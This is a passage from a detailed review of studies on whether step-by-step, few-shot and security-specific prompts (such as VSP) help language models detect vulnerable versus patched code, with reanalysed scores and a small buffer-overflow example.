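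Some of the published figures are hard to explain. On the zero-day set, which has equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, CodeLlama's direct results imply that it flagged 97% of the fixed functions and only 8% of the vulnerable ones. A model that could not distinguish them would flag both at about the same rate. An error in the labels or scoring is more likely than a model that can distinguish them but consistently gives the wrong answer. Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite show the same pattern. Excluding these three models' zero-day results does not change the conclusion, as naive CoT beats the direct question in 19 of the remaining 47 combinations.

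PrimeVul-Full has a smaller problem. GPT-3.5's recall of 3.11% would mean it detected 13.5 of the 435 vulnerable functions, so Nong and colleagues probably scored some models on fewer functions than the dataset contains. The differences for individual models are therefore less certain than the dataset's size suggests.

### Fourteen models on matched pairs

Most safe functions in PrimeVul-Full are unrelated to the vulnerable ones, so a model can raise its score by flagging riskier kinds of code. Steenhoek and colleagues ran a stricter test on SVEN's 386 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, trying seven kinds of prompt on 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and several open code models.

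Their simplest prompts were a direct question and a few-shot prompt whose examples gave answers without reasoning. A "contrastive" prompt also left out reasoning, but its examples included the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same function, to draw attention to small differences. Two other prompts added reasoning to the vulnerable examples. One used CVE descriptions, which explain what goes wrong and what an attacker could achieve. The other used output from Infer, a program that analyses code without running it and lists the statements that lead to a bug. This reasoning was much closer to a real security argument than the summaries in naive CoT.

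Asking for steps made little difference. The highest balanced accuracy from any combination of model and prompt was 54.5%, from StarCoder2. The contrastive and reasoning prompts together slightly improved the best result for 11 of the 14 models. Contrastive prompts alone improved it for 8, so only 3 models needed the reasoning prompts to improve.

Even these small gains may be partly due to luck. Steenhoek and colleagues designed their prompts partly by looking at results on a small development set or on all of SVEN, and then compared each model's best prompt with the rest. For a model that gives the two versions in a pair different verdicts 30% of the time, the standard error of balanced accuracy on 386 pairs is about 1.4 points. If seven prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score almost 2 points too high on average. Every prompt ran on the same functions,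 so the errors are probably correlated and the true bias smaller. The scores listed for the 14 models, apparently each model's best, average 52.2%, about 2 points above chance.

The pair results are similar. On average, the models gave both versions the same verdict in 69.7% of pairs. They got 16.3% of pairs right and reversed 14.0%, for a net score of 2.3. GPT-4 Turbo did somewhat better, with 18.9% right and 13.7% reversed, while DeepSeek-Coder reversed more pairs than it got right.

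The reasoning prompts may have performed worse because the safe examples lacked reasoning and because answers were limited to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That limit is ample for a verdict and a short explanation, but leaves little room for a careful analysis of SVEN's long functions. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from short reasoning in models of that generation, but weaker evidence about long reasoning.

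### Recent flaws in Linux and Chromium

Lu and Lagaisse tested four open models on VentiVul, which contains 263 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The vulnerabilities were disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the models' release. The few-shot prompt used complete pairs as examples, with equal numbers from Linux and Chromium, and they removed those pairs from the test. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and treat unreadable answers as wrong.

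| Model | Correct pairs, direct | Correct pairs, few-shot | Correct pairs, security checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 15 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 27 | 25 |

The direct question did best overall, although every model failed on at least 94% of pairs with every prompt. Mistral was the only model that improved with examples. With them, it flagged at least one vulnerable function for 46% of CVEs, up from 20%, but its correct pairs rose only from 11 to 15. In most of the newly detected cases, it must have flagged the patched version too. Lu and Lagaisse do not report reversed pairs, so their results do not give a net score.

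The checklist column shows results for the label-only prompt that the paper calls chain-of-thought. The study also limited answers to 384 tokens and switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning, so the column shows how a model performs when it is told what to consider but has no room to work through it.

### A study in which steps appear to help

In *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025) report by far the largest gain. They tested ten open models on 593 vulnerabilities and the patched code, taken from projects such as the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Xen. None of their four prompts contained solved examples, so examples cannot explain the differences.

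- **Baseline** asked whether the code contained a particular CWE type and accepted only yes or no.
- **CoT** set out six stages: code structure, vulnerability patterns, attack surface, function and data flow, the decision, and possible improvements.
- **Think** required the model to write its reasoning in one labelled section and its assessment in another.
- **Think & Verify** had the model reach an initial verdict, check its own reasoning, and then give a confidence score and a severity rating.

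With the last three, the model could also say it was not sure, which counted as wrong. The first four columns of figures below are averages from the study or are calculated directly from them. The last column gives estimated accuracy with the unsure answers excluded.

| Prompt | Correct on vulnerable code, % | Correct on patched code, % | Average of the two, % | Unsure, % | Average without unsure answers, % |
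|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.7 | 34.0 | 35.3 | Not reported | – |
| CoT | 44.9 | 54.9 | 49.9 | 20.3 | 62.6 |
| Think | 55.5 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 17.3 | 64.7 |
| Think & Verify | 57.9 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 9.1 | 63.6 |

Think & Verify appears to beat the baseline by more than 22 points. But a score of 35% is hard to explain on a yes-or-no question, since a model that gave the same answer every time would average 50%.

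The results for individual models suggest a scoring error. With the baseline prompt, the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model was right on 0.34% of the vulnerable code, so it almost always answered "no". It should have been right on nearly all of the patched code, where "no" is the correct answer, but its reported score there is 49.92%. For eight of the ten models, the patched score is within about one point of half the score we would expect from their answers on the vulnerable code. Dividing the number of correct answers by twice the number of samples would produce this pattern.

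If the patched scores are doubled, each of these eight models averages between 49% and 51.1% when asked directly, as expected if they were mostly guessing. The same models average 57.2% with Think & Verify, a gain of about 7 points, which is still larger than in most other studies.

A small additional test supports this reading. Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the comparison on vulnerabilities discovered in 2025, after the models' training data ended. With the baseline prompt, CodeLlama 34B scored 0% on vulnerable code and 100% on patched code, as a model that always answers "no" would. The average over all ten models rose from 47.5% with the baseline to 59.3% with Think & Verify. Seven models improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test contained only about 20 vulnerabilities, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

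CodeLlama 34B also shows that a prompt can change a model's bias without making it more accurate. With Think & Verify, it went from always answering "no" to usually answering "yes" when asked whether code was vulnerable. It was right on 80% of the new vulnerable code but only 10% of the patched code, and its average accuracy fell from 50% to 45%.

The last column of the table is relevant to a narrower claim, that self-checking improves on ordinary step-by-step prompting. Think & Verify scored 8 points higher than CoT overall, but only about 1 point higher when unsure answers are excluded. It mainly made the models give a definite verdict more often. That may be useful to someone who needs an answer for every function, but it isn't evidence that the models analyzed the code better.

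*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) also found that all the models it tested did relatively better when the prompt cast them as security experts and gave them guidelines for a human-like, multi-step analysis. The improvement was still not enough for practical use.

### Do examples without steps help?

The evidence on examples is also mixed. The clearest gain comes from a different task, in which the model must identify the vulnerable lines. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), few-shot prompting reduced GPT-4o's miss rate for vulnerable lines from 57% to 43% and its false positive rate from 3.2% to 0.9%. Both error rates fell, so the model cannot have improved just by flagging more code. Balanced accuracy rose from about 70% to 78%.

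For whole functions, *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that few-shot prompting did about as well as zero-shot prompting. The choice of examples may matter. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested two ways of choosing them, one based on the model's consistent mistakes and the other on similarity to the code in question. Some versions beat the baseline, but the benefit varied across models and datasets. Nong and colleagues also retrieved the ten most similar examples for each function and found no significant difference in F1 from asking directly (*p* = 0.60).

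In *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT between one and six examples from the same project as the function being tested. ChatGPT found only 12.5% of the vulnerable functions, with an F1 of 0.078. This early model performed poorly even with examples, but the result doesn't show whether the examples helped.

Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, compared zero-shot, few-shot and step-by-step prompts in 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite with more than 2,000 cases. They concluded that zero-shot prompts worked best, but their paper gives only the zero-shot scores. It also ranks models by F1, and a detector that flagged every case in this test would have an F1 of about 0.69. Seven of the ten models listed, including GPT-4o, scored within 0.05 of that.

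### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues, PrimeVul-Full | Direct question to naive CoT | F1 up in 5 models, down in 5 | Average F1 +0.004, balanced accuracy +0.7 points |
| Nong and colleagues, all datasets | Same examples, without and with line-by-line steps | F1 up in 21 of 50 combinations, down in 29 | Not significant |
| Nong and colleagues, all datasets | Direct question to few-shot | F1 up in 25 of 50, down in 24 | Not significant |
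| Steenhoek and colleagues | Simple prompts to contrastive or reasoning prompts | Best result slightly up in 11 of 14 models | No score above 55% balanced accuracy |
| Ding and colleagues | Two-shot to step-by-step, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | One down, one up | Net score −2.3 and +1.2, within noise |
| Lu and Lagaisse | Direct question to few-shot | Correct pairs up in 1 model, down in 3 | 37 to 27 across four models |
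| Zibaeirad and Vieira | Direct question to Think & Verify | Up | 22 points as reported, about 7 after correcting the likely error in eight models |
| Johnson and colleagues | Zero-shot to few-shot or step-by-step | Down | No figures given |

The results disagree partly because gains tend to be largest where asking directly worked badly. On PrimeVul-Full, naive CoT raised F1 for three of the four models with the lowest direct scores and lowered it for three of the four with the highest. GPT-3.5 improved on every dataset with either examples or steps, which suggests that the prompts helped mainly by getting it to give a definite answer. However, some of this pattern would appear by chance, because a model that scores unusually low on one prompt will tend to score higher on the next.

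The measured benefit of step-by-step prompting also depends on which safe code is used for comparison. Steenhoek and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Lu and Lagaisse compared each vulnerable function with its own patched version and found little or no benefit. Gemini could reach 78% balanced accuracy on PrimeVul-Full because most of the safe functions there had no vulnerable version in the dataset. A prompt that helps a model recognise risky-looking code could improve its score on such a dataset and still not help it tell a vulnerable function from its patched version.

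Zibaeirad and Vieira also used patched code, so this cannot explain their gain. But their samples contained much more context. Only 27 of the 593 samples were a single function, and the rest included several functions that the fix had changed, often from different files. Their prompts also asked the models to examine data flow, which the rules for naive CoT largely excluded. Either difference could explain the gain, but the study did not vary them separately.

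None of the four largest comparisons tested the simplest version, which is to ask the direct question, add "Let's think step by step", and leave the model enough room to answer. Nong and colleagues supplied summaries in solved examples, Steenhoek and colleagues supplied short arguments, Lu and Lagaisse accepted only a label, and Zibaeirad and Vieira prescribed the stages or the format. The phrase that did so well on arithmetic has therefore been tested less on vulnerability detection than you might assume from the number of "chain-of-thought" results.

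## Do steps written for security analysis do better than general ones?

Steps written for security analysis did better in the largest comparison, where worked examples containing them gave a higher F1 than line-by-line summaries of the same examples in all 50 combinations of model and dataset. On vulnerabilities published after the models' training data ended, the gain was smaller and less certain, and for GPT-4o it seems to come entirely from flagging more code as vulnerable. Describing the steps in the prompt without worked examples had no consistent effect.

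### Reasoning about part of a function

Nong, Hu and colleagues introduced a security-specific prompt, vulnerability-semantics-guided prompting (VSP), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting of Large Language Models for Discovering and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities* (2024). Much of the same group tested it again in 2026. "Vulnerability semantics" is their name for the part of a program's behaviour that makes it vulnerable. In practice, this means sensitive statements, such as memory accesses, arithmetic and pointer operations, plus the statements that feed values into them or determine whether they run. The group expected a narrower analysis to work better because only a few lines of a function usually matter for a vulnerability, and language models handle short text better than long text.

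Their textbook example is a function that copies a list of offers into an array. This is a slightly altered version:

```c
1  void collect_offers(struct peer *p) {
2      int sum = 0;
3      int step = 1;
4      int count = get_count(p);
5      int offers[MAX_OFFERS + 1];
6      for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
7          offers[i] = get_offer(p, i);
8          sum += step;
9      }
10     report(sum);
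11 }
```

The array has room for `MAX_OFFERS + 1` entries. The number of offers comes from `p`, which the function doesn't control, and nothing prevents that number from exceeding the array's size.

A line-by-line summary, as in naive CoT, would describe the whole function in order. The function sets two variables, gets the number of offers, declares an array, fills the array in a loop while updating `sum`, and reports `sum`. This summary would be accurate, but it would not compare the number of offers with the size of the array.

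A VSP example makes that comparison in two steps.

1. Select the relevant lines. Start at the input `p` in line 1 and follow it forward to `count` in line 4, the loop in line 6 and the write in line 7. Then work back from the write to line 5, which fixes the size of the array. Lines 2, 3, 8 and 10 drop out.
2. Reason about the selected lines. The loop runs `count` times. If `count` is greater than `MAX_OFFERS + 1`, line 7 writes past the end of the array, so the function is vulnerable.

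A patch can add the condition `i < MAX_OFFERS + 1` to the loop. The same procedure selects the same lines in the patched version, but the reviewer now finds the limit in line 6.

The researchers selected the lines in the worked examples. For a new function, the model must select the lines itself, without a program to trace data. Nong and colleagues stress in the 2026 study that VSP steers the model's attention but doesn't make its analysis complete.

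GPT-3.5's answers about `esp_do_dma` show the intended effect of VSP. With naive CoT, the model failed to flag the function. With VSP, it picked out the length of the data and the copy into the command buffer, and correctly concluded that the buffer might be too small. However, the function doesn't show how big the buffer is, so GPT-3.5 was relying on the absence of a visible check. The same reasoning would produce a false alarm if the calling code had already checked the length.

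### The 2024 result

The 2024 study used GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, all now long out of date. It covered five types of memory-related weakness and put 20 worked examples in the prompt (the description of the method speaks of 20 pairs). In the main test, the question named the type to look for, as in "Does the following code have a CWE-xxx vulnerability?" These are the F1 scores on 500 pairs of vulnerable and patched samples from real projects:

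| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.036 | 0.351 | 0.047 |
| Few-shot | 0.008 | 0.341 | 0.305 |
| Naive CoT | 0.090 | 0.227 | 0.234 |
| Zero-shot VSP (steps described, no examples) | 0.046 | 0.402 | 0.239 |
| VSP | 0.585 | 0.448 | 0.364 |
| VSP with examples of other weakness types | 0.563 | 0.440 | 0.354 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.585 with VSP and 0.090 with naive CoT, the best prompt that did not use any form of VSP. The paper's abstract reports this difference as a "553%" improvement.

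The percentage is so large mainly because the baseline is so low. Half the samples are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than any entry in the table. A detector that ignored the code and flagged samples at random would score 0.036 by flagging about 2% of them, 0.090 by flagging about 5%, and 0.585 by flagging about 70%. GPT-3.5 may have learned from the worked examples how to find vulnerabilities, or it may have become much more willing to report them. Either change would raise F1, so we can't tell from the score which one happened. On 500 pairs of synthetic programs, where GPT-3.5 already scored 0.563 when asked directly, VSP raised its F1 only to 0.653.

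Nong and colleagues also reported in 2024 that VSP found 22 newly disclosed vulnerabilities, compared with 9 for the direct question. Their percentages imply a total of 55 cases. This is a larger gain than most prompts achieve, but these counts don't show how often VSP would have raised false alarms.

### Ten models in 2026

The 2026 study is a better test because it covers more models and the question it gives them does not name a weakness type. VSP and naive CoT use the same 20 code examples, so the two prompts differ mainly in the content of their written steps. The results below are for PrimeVul-Full, with balanced accuracy calculated as before.

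| Model | F1, naive CoT | F1, zero-shot VSP | F1, VSP | Balanced accuracy, naive CoT, % | Balanced accuracy, zero-shot VSP, % | Balanced accuracy, VSP, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.417 | 71.9 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.173 | 0.181 | 0.279 | 56.6 | 56.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.193 | 0.258 | 0.317 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.104 | 0.215 | 0.355 | 53.2 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
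| Llama 2 7B | 0.177 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.202 | 0.191 | 0.211 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.127 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.107 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.070 | 0.199 | 0.210 | 51.9 | 68.3 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.179 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| Average | 0.146 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 66.4 |

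All ten models had higher F1 and balanced accuracy with VSP than with naive CoT, though Llama 2 13B's balanced accuracy barely changed. All ten also did better with VSP than with the direct question, which averaged an F1 of 0.143 and a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. Balanced accuracy rose by about 8 points, so the models cannot just have been flagging more code.

They still made many mistakes. With VSP, GPT-4o flagged about 39% of the vulnerable functions and 2% of the safe ones. Safe functions are so much more common in this dataset that two-thirds of its warnings were false.

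Across five datasets, VSP had a higher F1 than each of naive CoT, the direct question and few-shot prompting in all 50 combinations of model and dataset. Nong and colleagues found each of these differences significant (*p* < 0.001). This consistency is surprising because some of the margins are far smaller than the sampling noise. On the 103 newest vulnerabilities, for instance, Falcon's F1 was 0.389 with VSP and 0.387 with the direct question, and chance should have reversed a few results this close.

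The comparison also favours VSP because naive CoT was deliberately weak. Neither study tested a plain "think step by step" prompt, which would leave the model free to compare `count` with the size of the array.

### Vulnerabilities published after training

The 103 vulnerabilities in the zero-day set became public after October 2023, the latest training cutoff of any model tested, so the models are less likely to have seen them or their fixes in training. The best F1 from any model on this set rose only from 0.471 without VSP to 0.487 with it, and Nong and colleagues describe the improvements as "limited or marginal for some models".

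F1 is a poor guide here as well, since flagging everything would again score 0.67, above every prompted result in the study. The published recall and precision allow a better test. With equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, the share of fixed functions that a model flags is

false alarm rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1).

For Claude 3 Sonnet with VSP, the false alarm rate is 0.320 × (1 / 0.702 − 1) = 0.136. The net score is recall minus the false alarm rate. The table gives the results for the seven general-purpose models.

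| Model | F1, direct | F1, VSP | False alarms, direct, % | False alarms, VSP, % | Net score, direct | Net score, VSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.241 | 0.414 | 20.4 | 27.8 | −3.9 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.440 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.056 | 0.425 | 1.9 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.375 | 0.487 | 14.0 | 37.7 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.463 | 0.470 | 43.1 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
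| Llama 2 13B | 0.471 | 0.485 | 52.9 | 22.6 | −5.9 | 16.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.387 | 0.389 | 38.9 | 46.1 | −5.6 | −10.8 |

F1 and the net score often lead to different conclusions. GPT-4o has the highest F1 with VSP, a gain of 0.11, but its net score fell because it flagged 18 points more of the vulnerable functions and 24 points more of the fixed ones. Claude 3's F1 hardly changed, but its net score rose from 1 to 18. It flagged 33 vulnerable functions instead of 39, and 14 fixed functions instead of 38.

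The seven models' average net score rose from about 0 to 9. A score of 9 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of about 54%, so VSP probably helped most of these models tell vulnerable code from fixed code, but they remained close to chance.

The changes for individual models are uncertain. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of each change would be roughly 6 to 10 points, and only Claude 3 and Llama 2 13B gained about two standard errors or more. GPT-4o's loss could easily be due to chance. Nong and colleagues also ran VSP at four higher settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Claude 3's net score fell from 18 to between 12 and 17, still an improvement over the direct question. GPT-4o's rose to between 8 and 10 but never reached its score with the direct question.

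The published figures for this dataset have other problems. GPT-4o's recall does not correspond to a whole number of functions out of 103, so its figures are approximate. The table leaves out the three code models because their results on this set again look like an error in labelling or scoring. Some of the study's Matthews correlation coefficients also contradict its recall and precision. For example, Falcon's VSP run has a coefficient of +0.09 in one table and −0.11 in another.

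Naive CoT is harder to compare with VSP on these vulnerabilities. Claude 3 and Falcon have identical figures for naive CoT, few-shot prompting and zero-shot VSP, presumably because someone copied the wrong rows. Of the other five models, Gemini and both Llama 2 models had a higher net score with VSP than with naive CoT. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had a lower one, and GPT-4o's fell from about 15 to 7. VSP therefore did not beat naive CoT on net score for every model, as it did on F1.

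Nong and colleagues think the weaker results on new vulnerabilities suggest that the models had seen the older ones in training. That may be part of the reason, but the new set is also harder because all its safe functions are patched versions of vulnerable ones. With VSP, GPT-4o flagged 2% of the safe functions in PrimeVul-Full and 38% of the patched functions in the new set. Gemini flagged 4% and 28%. Much of VSP's advantage on PrimeVul-Full may therefore come from recognising risky kinds of code.

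The clearest evidence that the steps themselves help comes from a related task. Nong and colleagues told the models that each of the 103 functions was vulnerable and asked which of five weakness types it had, so a model could not improve its score by flagging more code. Claude 3's score (micro-averaged F1, which is close to accuracy here) was 25% with the direct question, 23% with naive CoT and 40% with VSP. GPT-4o scored 22%, 23% and 39%. Always choosing the most common type would be right for 26 of the 103, or 25%, so these two models clearly beat that strategy only with VSP.

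### Worked examples or instructions?

VSP takes a lot of work to prepare because someone has to write out the analysis of every example. Zero-shot VSP avoids this work by replacing the examples with a short instruction to approximate the semantics that make the code vulnerable and then reason about the dependencies in it.

The instruction did not reliably help. Compared with the direct question, it raised F1 in 25 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset, lowered it in 24 and left it unchanged in one. Few-shot prompting, which supplied the examples without written steps, had similarly mixed results. Only examples with security-specific steps improved F1 consistently.

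The instruction alone did better on PrimeVul-Full, where it raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.191 to 0.215. With the worked examples, F1 reached 0.355. Average balanced accuracy over the ten models rose from 57.7% to 62.4% with the instruction alone and to 66.4% with the examples, so the instruction accounted for roughly half the gain. Qwen2.5-Coder had higher balanced accuracy without the examples than with them, but its F1 was slightly lower because it raised more false alarms.

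A longer instruction might work better than the single sentence Nong and colleagues used. Zibaeirad and Vieira used prompts that contained no examples but described the stages of a security review in detail, and they probably gained about 7 points. Telling the model that it is a security expert does not replace this detail. Nong and colleagues added "You are an expert in software security and vulnerability analysis" to VSP, and the effect was negligible.

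A model may not follow worked examples. Nong and colleagues inspected 481 wrong detection verdicts with VSP and attributed 16% to the model not following the examples. In one case, Claude 3 skipped the analysis and gave a brief general answer. The examples may also be too long for small models. Falcon can process only 2,048 tokens, or about 100 for each of 20 examples, and the array example with its written steps is longer than that. This makes Falcon's results with VSP hard to interpret.

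### Steps or extra information?

A security-specific prompt can also help by giving the model information it lacks. VSP's worked examples show which weakness types may appear, and in the 2024 study they also explained what each type meant. The few-shot examples in that study gave only the final answers, so the two prompts differed in information as well as reasoning.

Nong and colleagues tested part of this in 2024 by writing VSP examples about five other weakness types. The change made little difference when the question named the type to look for (last row of the 2024 table). The model either transferred the method to new types or became more willing to flag code.

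The choice of examples mattered much more when the model had to name the weakness type itself. On real-world code, GPT-3.5's average F1 across the five types was 0.36 with matching examples and 0.20 with examples of other types. Llama 2's averages were 0.45 and 0.09. Knowing the likely answers clearly helped, but the large gain also required the written steps, since GPT-3.5 scored only 0.16 with matching examples that lacked them. In the 2026 study, the gains on PrimeVul-Full, which has 62 weakness types, suggest that VSP can also help when the examples cover only a few of the possible answers.

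Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT*, added two kinds of information about each function to the prompt: the order in which it calls other functions, and its data flow, which records the variables that each value comes from. They extracted both with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of code. They tested these additions with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT on 2,088 Java functions and 1,937 functions in C and C++. Separately, they split the task into steps over several rounds of conversation.

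For `collect_offers`, the call order would be `get_count`, `get_offer`, `report`, and the data flow would show that `count` comes from `p`. With this information, the model has to do less of the line selection that VSP requires, but it must still detect that `count` can exceed the size of the array. The patch adds a condition but no new call, so the call order stays the same and cannot help a model tell the patched and unpatched versions apart.

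Zhang and colleagues report that the extra information improved detection and that the multi-round steps improved it further. This suggests that both can help, at least when an early version of GPT-4 checks short functions.

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023), Khare and colleagues used a prompt that asks the model itself to trace the data flow. This adds steps but no facts about the code, so any gain over the direct question must come from the request for analysis. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis in Vulnerability Detection* (2024) combines descriptions of weakness types with reasoning steps that contrast vulnerable and safe examples. Because the descriptions also add information, a gain from the full prompt is evidence for the steps only if a version with the same descriptions and no written reasoning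 does worse.

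## Does the gain last in larger models and in models that reason by default?

In the few comparisons available, larger open models gained about as much from step-by-step prompting as smaller ones. There is too little evidence to tell whether models that reason by default also benefit. Researchers have varied how much recent models reason, but they have rarely tested whether asking such models to work step by step still helps.

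Detection can improve when a model has more parameters, when it writes more reasoning before it answers, or when the prompt asks it for steps. A new model often differs from an old one in both size and reasoning, so comparing the two does not show which difference affected detection.

### Do larger models detect vulnerabilities better?

In an early study, Steenhoek and colleagues compared different sizes of model within four families: Llama 2, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, and Mistral with its larger relative Mixtral. They found no correlation between size and balanced accuracy (R² = 0.02, *p* = 0.72). But with only ten models, even a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, and all of the models scored close to chance. Larger models did follow the prompt better. The 7B version of Code Llama often analysed the solved examples instead of the function in question, the 13B version did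 so less often, and the 34B version never did.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, which tested 13 models on 400 pairs. Given only the function, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Larger models did better when relevant surrounding code was added. DeepSeek-R1 then reached 67% accuracy, compared with about 60% for smaller models.

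The benefit of size was clear in only four of the ten broad weakness groups, which include out-of-bounds accesses, integer overflows and null pointer errors. Small models also had trouble with the longer prompts. A 7B reasoning model gave unusable answers in 32% of pairs, either repeating itself until it ran out of space or ignoring the required format. The prompts that caused this averaged about 12,300 tokens, compared with 5,800 for the others.

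These accuracies are not comparable with those from ordinary pair tests, because Li and colleagues marked the relevant lines in the prompt and credited a model for flagging a vulnerable function only if it gave the right reason. If a model flagged a patched function for an unrelated reason, they told it to ignore that issue and try again.

Cichoń and Dmitruk gave models only the function, and larger models still did better in one family. The table shows net scores on their 1,000 pairs for the families they tested at several sizes.

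| Family | Reasons before answering | Net score by size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Yes | 1.7B: 3.3; 4B: 9.6; 8B: 12.2; 14B: 14.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Usually | 4B: 2.3; 30B: 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | No | 1.5B: −0.3; 3B: −0.8; 7B: 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 | No | 4B: 0.6; 12B: 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | No | E4B: 4.4; 12B: 0.7; 26B: 7.1 |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | No | 3B: 0.5; 8B: 0.0; 14B: 0.2 |

Qwen3's rise from 1.7B to 14B is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely due to chance. Ministral 3 did not improve with size. This suggests that extra parameters help more when a model reasons before it answers, but the families also differ in their training data, which could explain the contrast.

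A model's family and generation can matter more than its size. Qwen3.6-27B had a net score of 20.5, close to the 21.7 of Grok 4.3, the best commercial model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6, about the same as Qwen3-8B, which is less than a fiftieth of its size.

Qwen3-8B beat Claude Opus 4.8 on pair-correct in four of the six sets of pairs and tied in one. On net score, it won in two, tied in one and lost in three.

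Newer models show a similar pattern. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) tested four models as agents that could search the project's code. Their results on 200 PrimeVul pairs give a net score of 18.5 for Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) and 23.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552 billion), a difference within sampling noise. Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than both, scoring 36.5 at medium reasoning effort.

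### Do larger models gain less from steps?

A larger model could need less help from the prompt, or it could make better use of the prompt. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested two families of code models at two sizes each, so their data allow a direct comparison between sizes. The table shows average accuracy on vulnerable and patched code, with the direct-prompt scores corrected for the likely scoring error.

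| Model | Direct question, % | Think & Verify, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 50.1 | 53.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.3 | 60.8 | 10.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 50.2 | 61.8 | 11.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 49.1 | 61.4 | 12.3 |

The larger model gained more in both families, though the difference was negligible for CodeLlama. Nong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2, where worked examples with security-specific steps raised balanced accuracy by 9 points at 7B and 12 points at 13B.

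The pattern reversed on Zibaeirad and Vieira's set of vulnerabilities from 2025, where the smaller models gained more. Qwen2.5-Coder gained 30 points at 7B and 17.5 at 32B, while CodeLlama gained 2.5 points at 7B and lost 5 at 34B. These figures are very noisy because the set has only about 20 vulnerabilities.

There is no good evidence that the benefit fades as models grow to about 30 billion parameters. The models tested are all old and did little better than chance when asked directly, so they had a lot of room to improve. A current model that already does well may have less to gain.

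### Does built-in reasoning help?

Cichoń and Dmitruk's prompt asked for the verdict first, so an ordinary model had to decide before writing any steps. A reasoning model works through the problem before it writes its verdict, so the results compare built-in reasoning with no written reasoning.

The models that reasoned did much better. Of the 61 open models, 22 completed a visible block of reasoning in at least half of their answers, and 13 of those had a net score above 5. Only two of the other 39 scored above 5, and one of them, gpt-oss-20b, also reasons but returns its reasoning separately. But 11 of the 15 models that scored above 5 are versions of Qwen, so something about Qwen other than reasoning may explain part of the difference.

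Comparing related models removes some of this uncertainty. Each row below shows the result for an ordinary model, then the result for a reasoning model from the same developer or built on the same base.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Flag rate, % | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct → Think | 76 → 82 | 0.60 → 0.64 | −0.9 → 4.9 |
| Phi-4-mini Instruct → Reasoning | 45 → 92 | 0.48 → 0.66 | 2.1 → 3.6 |
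| Foundation-Sec 8B Instruct → Reasoning | 46 → 89 | 0.47 → 0.65 | −1.9 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95 → 85 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.3 → 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 → DeepSeek-R1 | 74 → 79 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 2.6 → 12.6 |

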